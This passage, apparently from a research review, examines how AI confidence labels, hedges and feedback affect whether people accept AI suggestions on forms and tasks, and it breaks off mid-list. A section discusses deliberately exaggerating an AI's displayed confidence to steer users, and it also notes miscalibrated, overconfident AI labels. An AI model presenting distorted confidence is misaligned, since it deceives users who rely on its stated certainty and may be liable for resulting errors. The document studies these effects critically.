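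The teams were probably right to give the scores little weight. Their AI teammates came from different developers, and one system's 90% did not mean the same as another's. When the humans and the AI disagreed, the scores were close to useless for choosing between them. Decisions based on the scores were right 52.3% of the time, compared with 92.4% for decisions based on the team's own knowledge. Some players may have looked at a score without mentioning it, so the 2.2% figure probably understates how often they considered the scores. Nobody varied the scores experimentally, so the study can't show what effect well-calibrated scores would have had.

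### What people take "confident" to mean

Before running their experiment, Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users aged 16 to 29. All of them wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what a confidence percentage meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. Several switched between these meanings during their interview.

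One interviewee thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked its answer ("you double-checked, you verified") and that she wouldn't need to check it herself. On the example form, she would leave all 4 unflagged errors in place. Interviews with eight young people are too few to show how common her interpretation is, but they do show that a user can want a label, pay attention to it and still misunderstand it.

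Some of these misunderstandings can't arise with a single form field. A date of birth is either right or wrong, whereas a chatbot's paragraph about a medicine can be 85% accurate in the sense that most of its sentences are true. Users could still believe that "confident" means "verified", and may be more likely to believe it on a form, because official forms often contain values that someone has verified.

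People also interpret hedges in different ways. Kim and colleagues asked the 186 participants who had seen hedges why the system expressed uncertainty. Of these, 102 said the system had trouble with that particular question, perhaps because it had found conflicting information. That is a good reason to check the answer. A few suggested that the system was avoiding liability, following a rule about medical advice, or trying to seem human. Someone who sees a hedge as a legal disclaimer will probably ignore it.

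#### Words or numbers

Most of the interviewees preferred percentages to words because percentages seemed more exact, especially for important questions. Others found a percentage vague because it didn't explain where the number came from. One 17-year-old was happy with "high confidence" for simple questions but wanted 100% for anything about his health, although no system can guarantee that.

In the experiment, by contrast, before learning whether the answer was right, people who saw the words "high" or "low" trusted the chatbot slightly more than people who saw percentages. This doesn't show that words work better, because about half of the percentage group saw "30%", which is a blunter warning than "low confidence". Their lower trust may mean that they understood it. The gap in perceived accuracy between high and low confidence didn't differ detectably between formats.

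Percentages have one advantage on a form. A label of "60%" is harder to misread as "probably wrong" than "low confidence" is, provided the number is accurate and the user understands it as the chance that the suggestion is right.

People can also want confidence information without using it. Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American AI users, and 79% said it would be important to know when a chatbot was not confident in its health advice. But asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was among the least common ways they checked its answers. They more often looked for other information online or read the chatbot's sources. This is understandable, because a confidence rating can only help them decide whether to check an answer, and they still need other information to check it.

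### The user's confidence in themselves

People deciding whether to accept a suggestion also consider how sure they are of their own answer. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 27 people solved visual puzzles and rated their confidence from 1 to 5 before seeing an AI's answer. When the AI disagreed, each extra point of confidence cut the odds of adopting its answer by about 42%. For example, if half of the people with a confidence of 2 switched, about a quarter of those with a confidence of 4 would.

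In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2023), 135 people identified distorted images. They also switched less often when they were surer of their first answer. In the quiz tournament, teams that had no answer or weren't confident in theirs adopted an AI answer 96.3% of the time. A label can't affect that decision much, because the team has no real alternative.

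Relying on one's own confidence works if that confidence is accurate and independent of the AI, but seeing the AI's confidence can change it. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, had 270 people make 40 income predictions alone, 40 with an AI that displayed its confidence, and another 40 alone. While they worked with the AI, people's confidence in their own decisions moved towards the AI's, and the shift lasted after the AI was gone. The effect was weaker in people who learned after each decision whether they had been right.

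*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a similar difference when people worked with an AI. They rated their confidence in their decisions at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high, and between 5.5 and 5.7 when it was low. This difference may be justified, because if the AI's certainty is informative, a decision it supports is more likely to be right. The lasting change that Li and colleagues found is harder to justify, because people made the last 40 decisions without AI advice.

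On a pre-filled form, the user sees the system's value, and often its label, before forming an opinion. Suppose a clerk is checking a smudged digit that the system has read as an 8 and marked "confident". The label may make the clerk more sure that they see an 8 too. Their agreement then adds less evidence than it seems to, because it comes partly from the label.

### What the user can put in place of a doubtful value

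Whether following the labels improves the final answers depends on how accurate users are on their own. A user who accepts all 20 low-confidence suggestions on the example form gets 12 right. A user who follows the labels perfectly replaces all 20 with their own answers. They get 11 right if they are 55% accurate alone, which is slightly worse than accepting the suggestions, and 16 right if they are 80% accurate.

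The next table shows how many values on the whole form are correct, assuming that each user is equally accurate on every field and works without looking at the system's value.

| User's accuracy alone | Accept all 100 values | Replace the 20 doubtful values | Replace all 100 values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 88 | 87 | 55 |
| 80% | 88 | 92 | 80 |
| 98% | 88 | 95.6 | 98 |

Replacing only the values labeled doubtful gives the most accurate form when the user's own accuracy is between 60% and 95%, which are the accuracies of the two groups of fields. Only the user who is right 80% of the time falls in that range. The 55% user would get the most accurate form by accepting everything, and the 98% user by filling in the whole form themselves. Following the labels would still let the 98% user do a fifth of the work and get only 2.4 fewer values right.

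The user's accuracy on the doubtful fields matters more here than their overall accuracy, and it may be much lower. If a coffee stain covers part of an invoice number, both the system and the user will find it hard to read. A user who is right 80% of the time on the whole form might be right only 55% of the time on the fields marked doubtful. Zhang and colleagues ran into this problem with income predictions. They suggested that better trust in the AI may not be enough unless people also have knowledge that the AI lacks.

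Most users would not replace every doubtful value, of course. They would look at each one and change it only if it seemed wrong. If $k$ is the share of right values that they keep and $c$ is the share of wrong values that they correct, the number of right values among the 20 is:

$$12k+8c$$

A user who accepts every value has $k=1$ and $c=0$, and ends up with 12 right values. A user who spoils a tenth of the right values loses 1.2 of them on average, and has to correct at least 15% of the wrong ones to make up for it. If they correct half of the wrong ones, they end up with 14.8 right values. So someone who would do badly on an empty form can still improve a pre-filled one, if they are better at recognising a wrong value than at producing the right one.

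Users can also improve their final answers if they know a few of the correct values for certain. Suppose a user has receipts for 5 of the 20 doubtful fields and knows nothing about the other 15. On average, 2 of the 5 values will be wrong. If the user corrects those and leaves the rest alone, 14 of the 20 will be right, up from 12.

It matters who is filling in the form, because some people know things the system doesn't. A taxpayer knows whether they moved house in March, even if every document the system used has the old address. A clerk who checks a transcription against the same scan the system read has no such extra information, and can help only by reading the scan more accurately. That may be easy when a total is clearly printed, but the clerk may have no advantage when it is faded.

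### What happens to accuracy

The broadest evidence on accuracy is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It combines 370 effect sizes, each comparing people working with AI to people alone and to the AI alone. Most of the experiments predate today's language models.

On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. Showing the AI's confidence made no significant difference to either result. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers may want to focus less on confidence displays and more on what people and AI are each good at and how they divide the work.

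That claim goes a bit further than the evidence, because the analysis compares experiments that displayed confidence with others that didn't, and those experiments also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems. Presumably only some of the displays were well calibrated. If those helped and the others hurt, the average effect could be close to zero even though individual displays had large effects. The result is good evidence that adding a confidence display doesn't automatically improve decisions, but weaker evidence about how an accurate display affects people who can use it.

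It did matter whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed them by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Part of this shortfall comes from the comparison itself, because when the AI is much better, the team can match it only if people almost never overrule it wrongly.

Two tasks from a single research project, both with an AI that was right 73% of the time, show the difference.

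| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

If people and the AI made their mistakes independently, which is surely only roughly true, then in cases where exactly one of them was right, it would have been the person 31% of the time for hotel reviews and 61% of the time for birds. So someone judging hotel reviews would usually have made things worse by insisting on their own answer. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. The bird result fits this, since 90% is well above what people would have scored by always following their own judgment or always following the AI's.

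Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same 74 papers in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, and offer another explanation for the disappointing average, which is that most of the experiments gave people no chance to learn. The typical experiment had a single session of about 30 decisions, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the papers included any such feedback.

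Teams with feedback scored 0.12 standard deviations above the better of human or AI alone, and teams without it scored 0.17 below. Neither figure was clearly different from zero, and the evidence that the two groups differed was weak. The evidence was stronger in experiments where the AI explained its answers, with teams scoring 0.30 above that baseline with feedback and 0.31 below it without. The reanalysis reports no matching result for confidence labels.

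None of the experiments randomly assigned people to get feedback or not, so something else about the studies with feedback may explain the difference. Feedback is still a plausible explanation, because people can't know how reliable a system's "90%" label is until they see how often suggestions with that label are right. Many people who fill in forms never find out which of the values they accepted were wrong.

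More recent experiments compared people who saw confidence information with people who didn't, on the same task. Cohen and colleagues gave groups of 20 people either an AI's answers alone or the answers with a probability for each option. The AI was right 60% of the time in every group. On visual puzzles, people who saw probabilities got 60.5% right, which was not significantly better than any other group with AI help. On logical reasoning questions from the American law school admission test, they got 47.0% right, compared with 48.5% for people who saw only the answers.

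On the law school questions, the probabilities seem to have made people more sceptical of the AI's answers, right or wrong. People who saw them accepted 55.0% of the AI's right answers, compared with 62.5% for people who saw only the answer. They also found the right answer more often when the AI was wrong, 35.0% of the time compared with 27.5%. The two effects roughly cancelled out. The groups were so small that all of these differences could be due to chance.

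People did poorly on the visual puzzles without AI, with one group getting only 24.6% right. Those who saw the AI's probabilities didn't make full use of them. The researchers later took these people's answers and replaced each one with the AI's answer if the AI's top option was far enough ahead of its next one. This rule raised accuracy to 69.5%. Nearly all of the gain came from accepting more of the AI's right answers, so these people had been too reluctant to follow the AI when it was confident. The comparison somewhat overstates the rule's benefit because the researchers applied it to answers they already had.

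Kim and colleagues found that first-person hedges raised accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%, even though the researchers had placed the hedges without regard to whether the AI was right. This improvement is puzzling at first sight, because hedges placed that way can't help anyone find the AI's errors.

The likely explanation is that the AI was less accurate than people working without it. It was right on only four of the eight questions, while people without it got 74.2% right, mostly by searching the web. Anything that made people less willing to accept the AI's answers was therefore likely to help. In the group with first-person hedges, people were about as accurate when the AI's answer was unhedged (73.6%) as when it was hedged (75.7%), which suggests that the hedges made them more cautious in general. If the AI had been right 90% of the time, the same hedges would mostly have cast doubt on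 right answers and could easily have lowered accuracy.

The hedges also undid only part of the harm from wrong answers. On questions the AI got wrong, people without it were right 64.7% of the time, while people who saw its answer unhedged were right only 33.0% of the time. People in the first-person group who saw a wrong answer with a hedge were right 52.0% of the time. The wrong answer still influenced some of them, even though they had noticed the doubt and could search the web like everyone else.

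With the distorted images, the effect of showing confidence depended on how accurate the AI was. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues had each person identify 192 images, first alone and then with advice from one of three classifiers. One classifier was less accurate than people, one was about as accurate, and one was more accurate. Some people saw only the classifier's top choice. Others saw all 16 possible answers in shades of green, with darker shades for higher confidence.

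Showing confidence raised the odds of a right final answer by 14% with the most accurate classifier and lowered them by 23% with the least accurate one. It had no significant effect with the middle classifier. If people would otherwise have been right 80% of the time, showing confidence would make them right about 82% of the time with the most accurate classifier and about 75% with the least accurate.

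Showing confidence cut the odds of switching to the classifier's answer by 30% with the most accurate classifier and raised them by 56% with the least accurate. With the most accurate one, people probably took pale shades as a reason to keep answers they were sure of. The display led people using the least accurate one to give up answers that were often better than the advice. Participants learned the right answer after every image, but this feedback alone didn't protect them from a misleading display.

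The display may also have influenced people for reasons unrelated to confidence. It showed the classifier's second and third choices, which people in the other condition never saw, and seeing them could have led people to switch answers even if they ignored the shading.

Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suspect that poor calibration explains the harm, because the least accurate classifier also had the least accurate confidence. Their experiment can't separate the effects of accuracy and calibration. A weak AI with well-calibrated labels might have been useful, since people could have taken its advice on the few images where its high confidence was justified. *Learning to Trust* comes closer to testing the labels themselves, by changing how confidence relates to accuracy and checking whether people learn to adjust.

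## What happens when the labels mislead, and do people learn to discount them?

People tend to follow misleading labels much as they follow accurate ones. They can learn to correct for confidence that is consistently too high or too low. However, the best evidence for this comes from an experiment in which participants found out immediately whether each suggestion was right, feedback that most people filling in forms don't get.

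### Following labels that carry almost no information

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. They answered each puzzle alone, then saw a simulated AI system's answer with a statement that the system was highly, moderately or slightly confident. They could then revise their answer.

The researchers had scripted the AI's answers and labels. Its answers were right on 10 of the 20 puzzles. On eight puzzles the label matched the truth, with a right answer labelled high or a wrong answer labelled low. On seven the label was mismatched, and on the remaining five it was medium. People's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the puzzles with matching labels and by 2 points on those with mismatched labels.

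Every participant used the same system, so this is not a comparison between a well-calibrated AI and a badly calibrated one, although the paper describes it that way. Calibration is a property of a whole set of labels, so one label on one puzzle can't be well or badly calibrated. Even perfectly calibrated labels will sometimes mislead, as they do for the 4 wrong values among the 80 confident ones on the example form.

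Together, the high and low labels in this experiment correctly indicated whether the AI's answer was right on 8 of 15 puzzles, barely better than a coin flip, but people still followed them. Someone who accepts answers with a high label and ignores those with a low one will do well on the matching puzzles, but will accept wrong answers and pass up right ones on the mismatched puzzles. That habit alone could produce the gap between 20 points and 2.

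The average gain across those 15 puzzles was about 12 points. No group saw the AI's answers without labels, so the experiment can't show whether the labels helped or hurt overall.

Low-confidence labels had an especially strong effect when the answer was right. Fregosi and colleagues calculated an odds ratio for people who started with a wrong answer and then saw the right one. A ratio above 1 means that more of them kept their wrong answer than switched. It was 6.29 when the right answer had a low label and 0.54 when it had a high one. People who started with the right answer and then saw a wrong one mostly kept their own, but they gave it up more often when the wrong answer had a high label.

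Fregosi and colleagues suggest that people may have sensed a problem with the mismatched labels, which made them more reluctant to change their minds. A simpler explanation is that people followed the labels, which would also have led them to reject right answers, because every right answer in the mismatched group had a low label. Participants also rated the advice as slightly more useful when the labels matched (2.21 on a four-point scale, compared with 2.09), but the difference between advice with high and low labels was much larger (2.48 compared with 1.87).

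The mismatched labels might have done more damage on an easier task. In a pilot study, people solved only about 26% of the puzzles alone, so a confident wrong answer usually replaced another wrong answer. For a taxpayer who knows their own income, it would replace a right one. The matching and mismatched labels were also on different puzzles, which everyone saw in the same order, so some of the gap between 20 points and 2 could come from how hard the puzzles were.

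### Noticing that the confidence is wrong

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, compared whole systems. They asked 126 people to say whether photos came from New York, Chicago or San Francisco, with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Its average confidence was 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for a third. Participants judged 10 photos, answered a survey and then judged 30 more, without being told which answers were right.

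Only 11 of the 42 people with the overconfident AI called it overconfident, and 12 of the 42 with the underconfident AI called it underconfident. Guessing at random among the survey's three options would have produced about 14 correct answers in each group. Most people thought the AI's confidence was about right.

They would have found it hard to do better. Without feedback, they could compare the AI's answers only with their own guesses. Even with feedback, 10 photos are too few to reveal a gap of 10 points, because an AI that really was right 80% of the time would still get 7 or fewer right in about a third of 10-photo sets. Larger gaps near the top of the scale are easier to spot. If an AI's labels show about 98% confidence, as GPT-5.6 Sol's often did in Sánchez's audit, a user who sees it get two out of ten such answers wrong has good reason to be suspicious.

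In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told each group before the first 10 photos whether its AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. After each of those photos, participants learned whether they were right, and after the tenth they saw the AI's overall accuracy. This time, about three quarters of the people with a miscalibrated AI described it correctly, though this is less impressive given that they had spent at least ten seconds on a screen showing the answer.

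The table shows what people did on the last 30 photos, for which they got no feedback in either experiment. The percentages are comparable only within a column, because the columns have different bases.

| AI's average confidence | Told about calibration? | Switched to the AI's answer | Switched to a wrong answer | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | No | 40.5% | 29.6% | 6.5 |
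| 70% | No | 57.0% | 28.2% | 11.9 |
| 80% | No | 69.6% | 41.3% | 7.2 |
| 60% | Yes | 44.9% | 32.1% | 7.0 |
| 70% | Yes | 58.8% | 29.1% | 12.5 |
| 80% | Yes | 46.1% | 31.6% | 8.0 |

The warning about overconfidence led people to accept fewer of the AI's wrong answers, but they also rejected more of its right ones, so their accuracy hardly improved.

The researchers told one group that the underconfident AI was right more often than its confidence suggested, which is a reason to rely on it more. But these people trusted its predictions less than people who weren't told this (4.4 versus 5.0 on a seven-point scale), and they didn't follow its advice significantly more often. They seem to have assumed that inaccurate confidence scores meant inaccurate answers.

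The wording could explain part of this. The explanation of overconfidence described an AI that claims 90% confidence but is right 70% of the time. That gap is twice as large as the real one, so people who took it literally would have discounted the scores too much. "Unconfident" also sounds like a criticism, even with a definition beside it. Because the warning and the feedback came together, we can't tell from the experiment which of them lowered trust.

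### Learning from immediate feedback

The participants in *Learning to Trust* had to work out for themselves what the AI's confidence meant. In each of 50 rounds, they watched an animation of coloured dots for one second, then saw which colour the AI thought was more common and how confident it was. They said whether the AI was right and immediately found out if they had judged correctly. Each colour had the same number of dots, so the AI's confidence was the only useful clue.

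The AI was right half the time for all 200 participants, but each participant saw one of four versions of its confidence. With the overconfident version, the best strategy was to believe the AI only when its confidence was above 75%. With the underconfident version, the cut-off was 25%. With the reversed version, low confidence meant the AI was probably right.

| AI's confidence | Correct judgments, rounds 1–10 | Correct judgments, rounds 41–50 |
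|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

By the end, people were as good at judging the overconfident AI as the standard one. They had learned to read its scores differently, which is more useful than trusting all its suggestions less.

The paper models this learning with two numbers for each person, baseline trust $b$ and sensitivity to confidence $w$. If $c$ is the AI's stated confidence and $v$ is the person's belief that the AI is right, then:

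$$\log\frac{v}{1-v}=b+w\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

The logarithms turn probabilities into log-odds, which are 0 for a probability of 50% and about 2.2 for 90%. Someone with $b=0$ and $w=1$ takes the stated confidence at face value. The average participant started with $b=0.60$ and $w=0.69$, so they gave the AI a 65% chance of being right when its stated confidence was 50% and an 89% chance when it was 90%.

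After each round, the model compares the person's belief with the outcome $g$, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. Both numbers then change in proportion to the error, at learning rates $\alpha_b$ and $\alpha_w$:

$$b\leftarrow b+\alpha_b\,(g-v)\qquad w\leftarrow w+\alpha_w\,(g-v)\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

Suppose the overconfident AI gives a wrong answer with 90% confidence. At that group's average learning rates after a wrong answer (0.46 for $b$ and 0.05 for $w$), baseline trust falls from 0.60 to 0.19 and sensitivity from 0.69 to 0.59. The person's belief in the next answer with 90% confidence falls from 89% to 82%, and their belief in an answer with 50% confidence falls from 65% to 55%, so one confident mistake makes them warier of all the AI's answers, including the less confident ones.

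Over 50 rounds, baseline trust fell to −1.9 with the overconfident AI and rose to 2.5 with the underconfident one. Sensitivity rose to between 2.7 and 2.9 in both groups. So these participants came to trust an underconfident AI more, while the people Li and colleagues told about underconfidence came to trust theirs less. I expect experience to teach this better than a definition, but the two tasks differ in too many ways to be sure that this explains the opposite results.

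The reversed confidence was much harder to learn. In that group, 44% of people still judged no more than 60% of the AI's answers correctly over the last 20 rounds, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. The average sensitivity of that 44% was almost exactly zero, so they had mostly stopped using the confidence rather than continuing to believe it. Those who succeeded had a sensitivity of −2.15, meaning they trusted the AI less when it was more confident.

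By the model's estimate, the successful learners changed their sensitivity about 30 times as fast as the others after the AI gave a wrong answer. The researchers had sorted people by how well they learned, so this estimate describes the difference between the groups more than it explains it.

The confidence scores in this experiment were also much more informative than most real ones. A person who used them perfectly would have judged the AI correctly 97% of the time. The distributions the researchers used imply an AUROC of about 0.998 before rounding, whereas the simple scores that Kumar tested on invoice fields had AUROCs of around 0.7. With scores like Kumar's, a confident mistake might reflect overconfidence or just bad luck, and people would take longer to learn the difference.

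*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023) found that as few as five miscalibrated answers, such as confident mistakes, reduced people's trust over many later interactions and made their work with the AI less effective. When the AI's confidence was wrong for only one type of input, people could learn to distrust it on just that type. A user who gets enough feedback might therefore learn to trust a "95%" label on printed fields but not on handwritten ones.

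### Track records and confidence scores

People seem to give more weight to an AI's track record than to its general level of confidence. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, asked 1,224 people to predict whether participants in a speed-dating event would want to see their date again. Each person made 20 predictions with help from a machine-learning model, learned how many the model had got right, and made another 20.

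The model's confidence was always between 50% and 80% for some people and between 80% and 100% for others. The researchers told people that its accuracy in earlier tests was either 60% or 90%. They also chose the first 20 cases so that the model would get either 11 or 19 right. In the second half, everyone saw the same predictions, 16 of which were right.

In both halves of the experiment, high confidence made people think the predictions were more likely to be right. But in the second half it had no detectable effect on how often they switched to the model's answer. The model's record in the first half had a large effect (0.75 standard deviations), and the accuracy figure from earlier tests had a smaller one (0.19).

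Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people may see accuracy as a fact and confidence as only an estimate. That is reasonable up to a point, but the participants were relying on a record of only 20 cases. The model was right 80% of the time in the second half for every participant, so records of 55% and 95% were both misleading.

This finding is about the average level of confidence, which is what inflated labels change. It doesn't show that people ignore labels on individual suggestions, because nobody in the experiment saw both high and low confidence, as the user of a form would. Someone whose model is always at least 80% confident can't use a low score to spot a doubtful answer, and may well stop looking at the scores.

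It does suggest that showing each label's track record could make the label more persuasive. A form could state, for example, that 950 of the last 1,000 values marked "confident" were right. None of these experiments tested that.

### When errors surface late or never

A user may not discover a wrong value on a form until months later, when a tax office writes to them or a supplier complains, and they may never discover it. In the model from *Learning to Trust*, every change in belief depends on the outcome $g$, so the model predicts that a user who never learns the outcome will keep reading the labels as they did on the first day.

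Late and patchy feedback is not much better. Suppose a software update makes the labels on the example form worse, so that it has 12 unflagged errors instead of 4. If the user learned about all of them, one or two forms would be enough to raise suspicion. But if only one error in ten surfaces, the user has a 28% chance of hearing about no errors from a given form, even with the worse labels. When they do hear about one, they also have to remember which label the value had.

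Following the labels makes this problem worse. A user who checks only the low-confidence fields learns how often those values are right, but not how often the confident ones are. The 200 people who judged the dots didn't have this problem, because they saw the outcome of every answer, including the ones they had accepted.

Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found that people who get no feedback judge a model by how often it agrees with them when they are confident in their own answers. On a form, they are likely to be confident about the easy fields. A clerk who sees that the system has read every printed name correctly may also trust its reading of faded invoice numbers, although reading printed names well is weak evidence that it can read faded digits.

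Some forms provide quick feedback. If a clerk enters a postcode and the address lookup fails, they know within seconds that something is wrong. Learning is most plausible for fields like this, and for staff who process hundreds of similar forms and later see which ones were returned. It is least plausible for someone who files one tax return a year.

### The case for exaggerated confidence

If people don't use accurate confidence well, inaccurate confidence might sometimes lead to better decisions. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou tested this idea in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (2022) with four tasks: identifying the period of a painting, the city in a photo, sarcasm in a comment and a person's income level. For each question, people marked their answer and confidence on a sliding scale, saw advice on the same scale, and could then move their marker. The "AI" advice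 was the average answer of an earlier group of people and was fairly well calibrated.

People changed their response only about half the time. The researchers trained one small neural network to predict when someone would respond to the advice and another to predict by how much. They used these networks to find the distortion of the advice that would lead to the best final answers. If $L$ is the original confidence in log-odds, the distorted confidence has the form:

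$$L'=\alpha L+\beta$$

Here $\alpha$ stretches the confidence and $\beta$ sets a minimum. With $\beta=1$, for example, no advice would appear with less than 73% confidence. The best distortion had a large $\beta$, so even very doubtful advice was shown with fairly high confidence.

The researchers then gave new participants either the original or the distorted advice. The distorted advice improved accuracy more on nearly all the tasks. In a follow-up with British participants, its advantage was 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 for cities. Across American and British participants combined, the improvement in accuracy was statistically significant.

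This result does contradict the view that better-calibrated labels always lead to better decisions. But the advice was more accurate than unaided people on all four tasks, so almost anything that made people follow it more often would help. For paintings, the advice was right 90% of the time, while people were right 64% of the time.

Another experiment in the same paper supports this explanation. The researchers gave some people painting advice that always showed the same very high confidence, so the display couldn't help them decide which answers to doubt. After adjusting for people's first answers, accuracy rose by 29.1 points with this constant display, 28.5 points with the optimised distortion and 19.0 points with the original confidence. These figures are rough because each group had fewer than 30 people, but there is no sign that the optimised distortion helped people tell good advice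 from bad. People who saw it reached about 83% accuracy, and would have scored 90% by accepting every suggestion.

Exaggerating confidence is much less attractive when users are more accurate than the system. On the example form, a user who is 98% accurate on their own would do much worse by accepting everything than by following the original labels. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test experts or study how people adapt over time.

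Users could adapt to exaggerated confidence labels, which would undo the benefit. The exaggeration has the same mathematical form as the correction that people learned in *Learning to Trust*, so a user with enough feedback could learn to reverse it. Its effect is therefore likely to last longest where users never find out which suggestions were wrong, which is also where unflagged errors are hardest to catch.

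Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, had a different reason for changing the numbers. According to prospect theory, an account of how people make choices under risk, people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. The paper uses this standard formula for the perceived probability:

$$w(p)=\frac{p^{\gamma}}{\bigl(p^{\gamma}+(1-p)^{\gamma}\bigr)^{1/\gamma}}$$

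With $\gamma=0.71$, a value from a survey of Americans, a stated probability of 90% feels like 79%, and 10% feels like 17%. The researchers reversed the formula so that a 79% chance would be shown as roughly 90% and therefore feel like 79%.

They tested this with 150 people who decided whether to cancel an outdoor activity based on a rain forecast, and 175 who decided whether to approve loans. Ordinary calibration made little difference to how closely people's decisions followed the model's predictions. Adding the adjustment to the calibrated predictions raised the correlation between decisions and predictions in both tasks, but reported trust didn't change.

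A higher correlation doesn't mean better decisions. People could follow the forecast more closely and still cancel picnics they should have kept, and the study doesn't report whether the adjustment led to fewer mistakes. Some of the increase may also be a statistical effect of the adjustment, which spreads the displayed probabilities further apart. A wider spread tends to raise a correlation even if people respond to each number as before.

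### Is it honest?

Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that their distorted advice can mislead users, and they don't recommend it for practical use. The prospect-theory adjustment is easier to defend because it is meant to make people's beliefs more accurate. If everyone really perceived 90% as 79%, showing "90%" when the AI's confidence was 79% would give them the right impression.

But the adjustment relies on a survey average, and people differ. Anyone who takes "90%" at face value will be overconfident, including people who have learned from experience what the numbers mean and an auditor who later wants to know how many of the values marked "90%" were right. The person who signs a form may also be liable for its errors, so they have a strong claim to know the real figure.

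The designer's interests may also differ from the user's. For example, a company that sells form-filling software benefits if customers accept its suggestions quickly. Li and colleagues warn that someone with an interest in the outcome could adjust an AI's confidence to steer users into choices that harm them. This would look the same from the outside as a well-meant adjustment.

Designers who exaggerate an AI's confidence without telling users are deceiving them, but disclosing the exaggeration may remove its benefit. When Li and colleagues told people about an AI's overconfidence, those people lost trust in its answers and gained less accuracy than people with a calibrated AI.

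No display is neutral, as defenders could point out, because someone has to decide where "high" begins, and that choice also affects how often people accept suggestions. But a designer can choose a threshold for its effects and still state it openly. If checking isn't worth the effort, the designer can lower the threshold and explain that "confident" now means right nine times in ten. Users then know what the label means and can still decide to check more.

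Confidence can also be adapted to people without making it false. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, showed that even a perfectly rational person may struggle to find the best way to use calibrated confidence, because it can require trusting some low-confidence suggestions more than high-confidence ones. Suppose a clerk can read some of the scans behind a form but not others:

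| Label | Scans the clerk can read | Scans the clerk can't read | All fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| "90%" | 79 of 80 right | 11 of 20 right | 90 of 100 right |
| "70%" | 35 of 50 right | 35 of 50 right | 70 of 100 right |

Both labels are perfectly calibrated overall. But when the clerk can't read the scan, which is when they most need help, values marked "90%" are right 55% of the time and values marked "70%" are right 70% of the time. The paper proposes calibrating the labels separately for different levels of the user's own confidence. In this example, the unreadable values marked "90%" would instead be marked "55%", which is more accurate and more useful.

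*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) tested this approach with 703 people playing an online card game. People made better decisions when the AI's confidence fitted better with their own, and adjusting the AI's confidence improved both the fit and the decisions. This approach is more attractive than exaggeration, but it is hard to use on a pre-filled form because the system would need to know how sure the user is about each field before showing its value.

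## What happens to errors that carry no warning?

People may miss more unmarked errors when other words are marked, but the evidence is mixed. In the closest test of this, people caught 71% of unmarked errors when other words on the page were marked, and 82% of comparable errors when no words were marked. That difference could be due to chance, and later experiments have produced conflicting results about whether it exists.

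### Doubtful words in dictated text

In *On the Benefits of Confidence Visualization in Speech Recognition*, Vertanen and Kristensson (2008) had 16 people dictate short passages of news text and then click on every wrong word in the transcript. Each person did 20 passages with plain text and 20 in which words the software had rated low in confidence were underlined in red. The lower the confidence, the stronger the red. The software corrected a wrong word as soon as someone clicked on it, so the experiment measured only whether people noticed errors.

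The underlining was almost invisible above 90% confidence, so the researchers split the errors at that point. They split the errors in the plain transcripts the same way, which shows how often people catch the same kinds of error without any marks.

| Software's confidence in the wrong word | Caught in plain text | Caught with underlining |
|---|---|---|
| 90% or lower (visibly underlined) | 81% | 92% |
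| Above 90% (no visible underlining) | 82% | 71% |
| All errors | 81% | 84% |

The gain on underlined errors is well supported (p = 0.001). The loss on errors that were not underlined is not statistically significant (p = 0.085), and neither is the overall difference. With only 16 people, a true loss of 11 points could easily fail to reach significance, so the experiment doesn't establish whether the loss is real.

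The plain-text column shows that people who saw no marks caught the errors the software was confident about as often as the other errors, so those errors were not harder to spot in themselves. Participants had just read the passage aloud and knew roughly what it should say, an advantage many clerks lack. They were no faster with underlining (9.7 seconds per passage, compared with 9.0), so if they did neglect the unmarked words, they saved no time by doing so.

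Newer speech recognition still leaves many errors unmarked. In *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*, Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025) analysed recent models and ran a study with 36 people. Confidence scores correlated with accuracy, but classifiers that used them to mark errors often missed errors or marked many correct words.

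### Translators, programmers and radiologists

Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *QE4PE*, studied professional translators who corrected machine translations from English into Italian or Dutch. In each language, three translators worked without highlights and three worked with each of these kinds:

- highlights on words that earlier translators had changed
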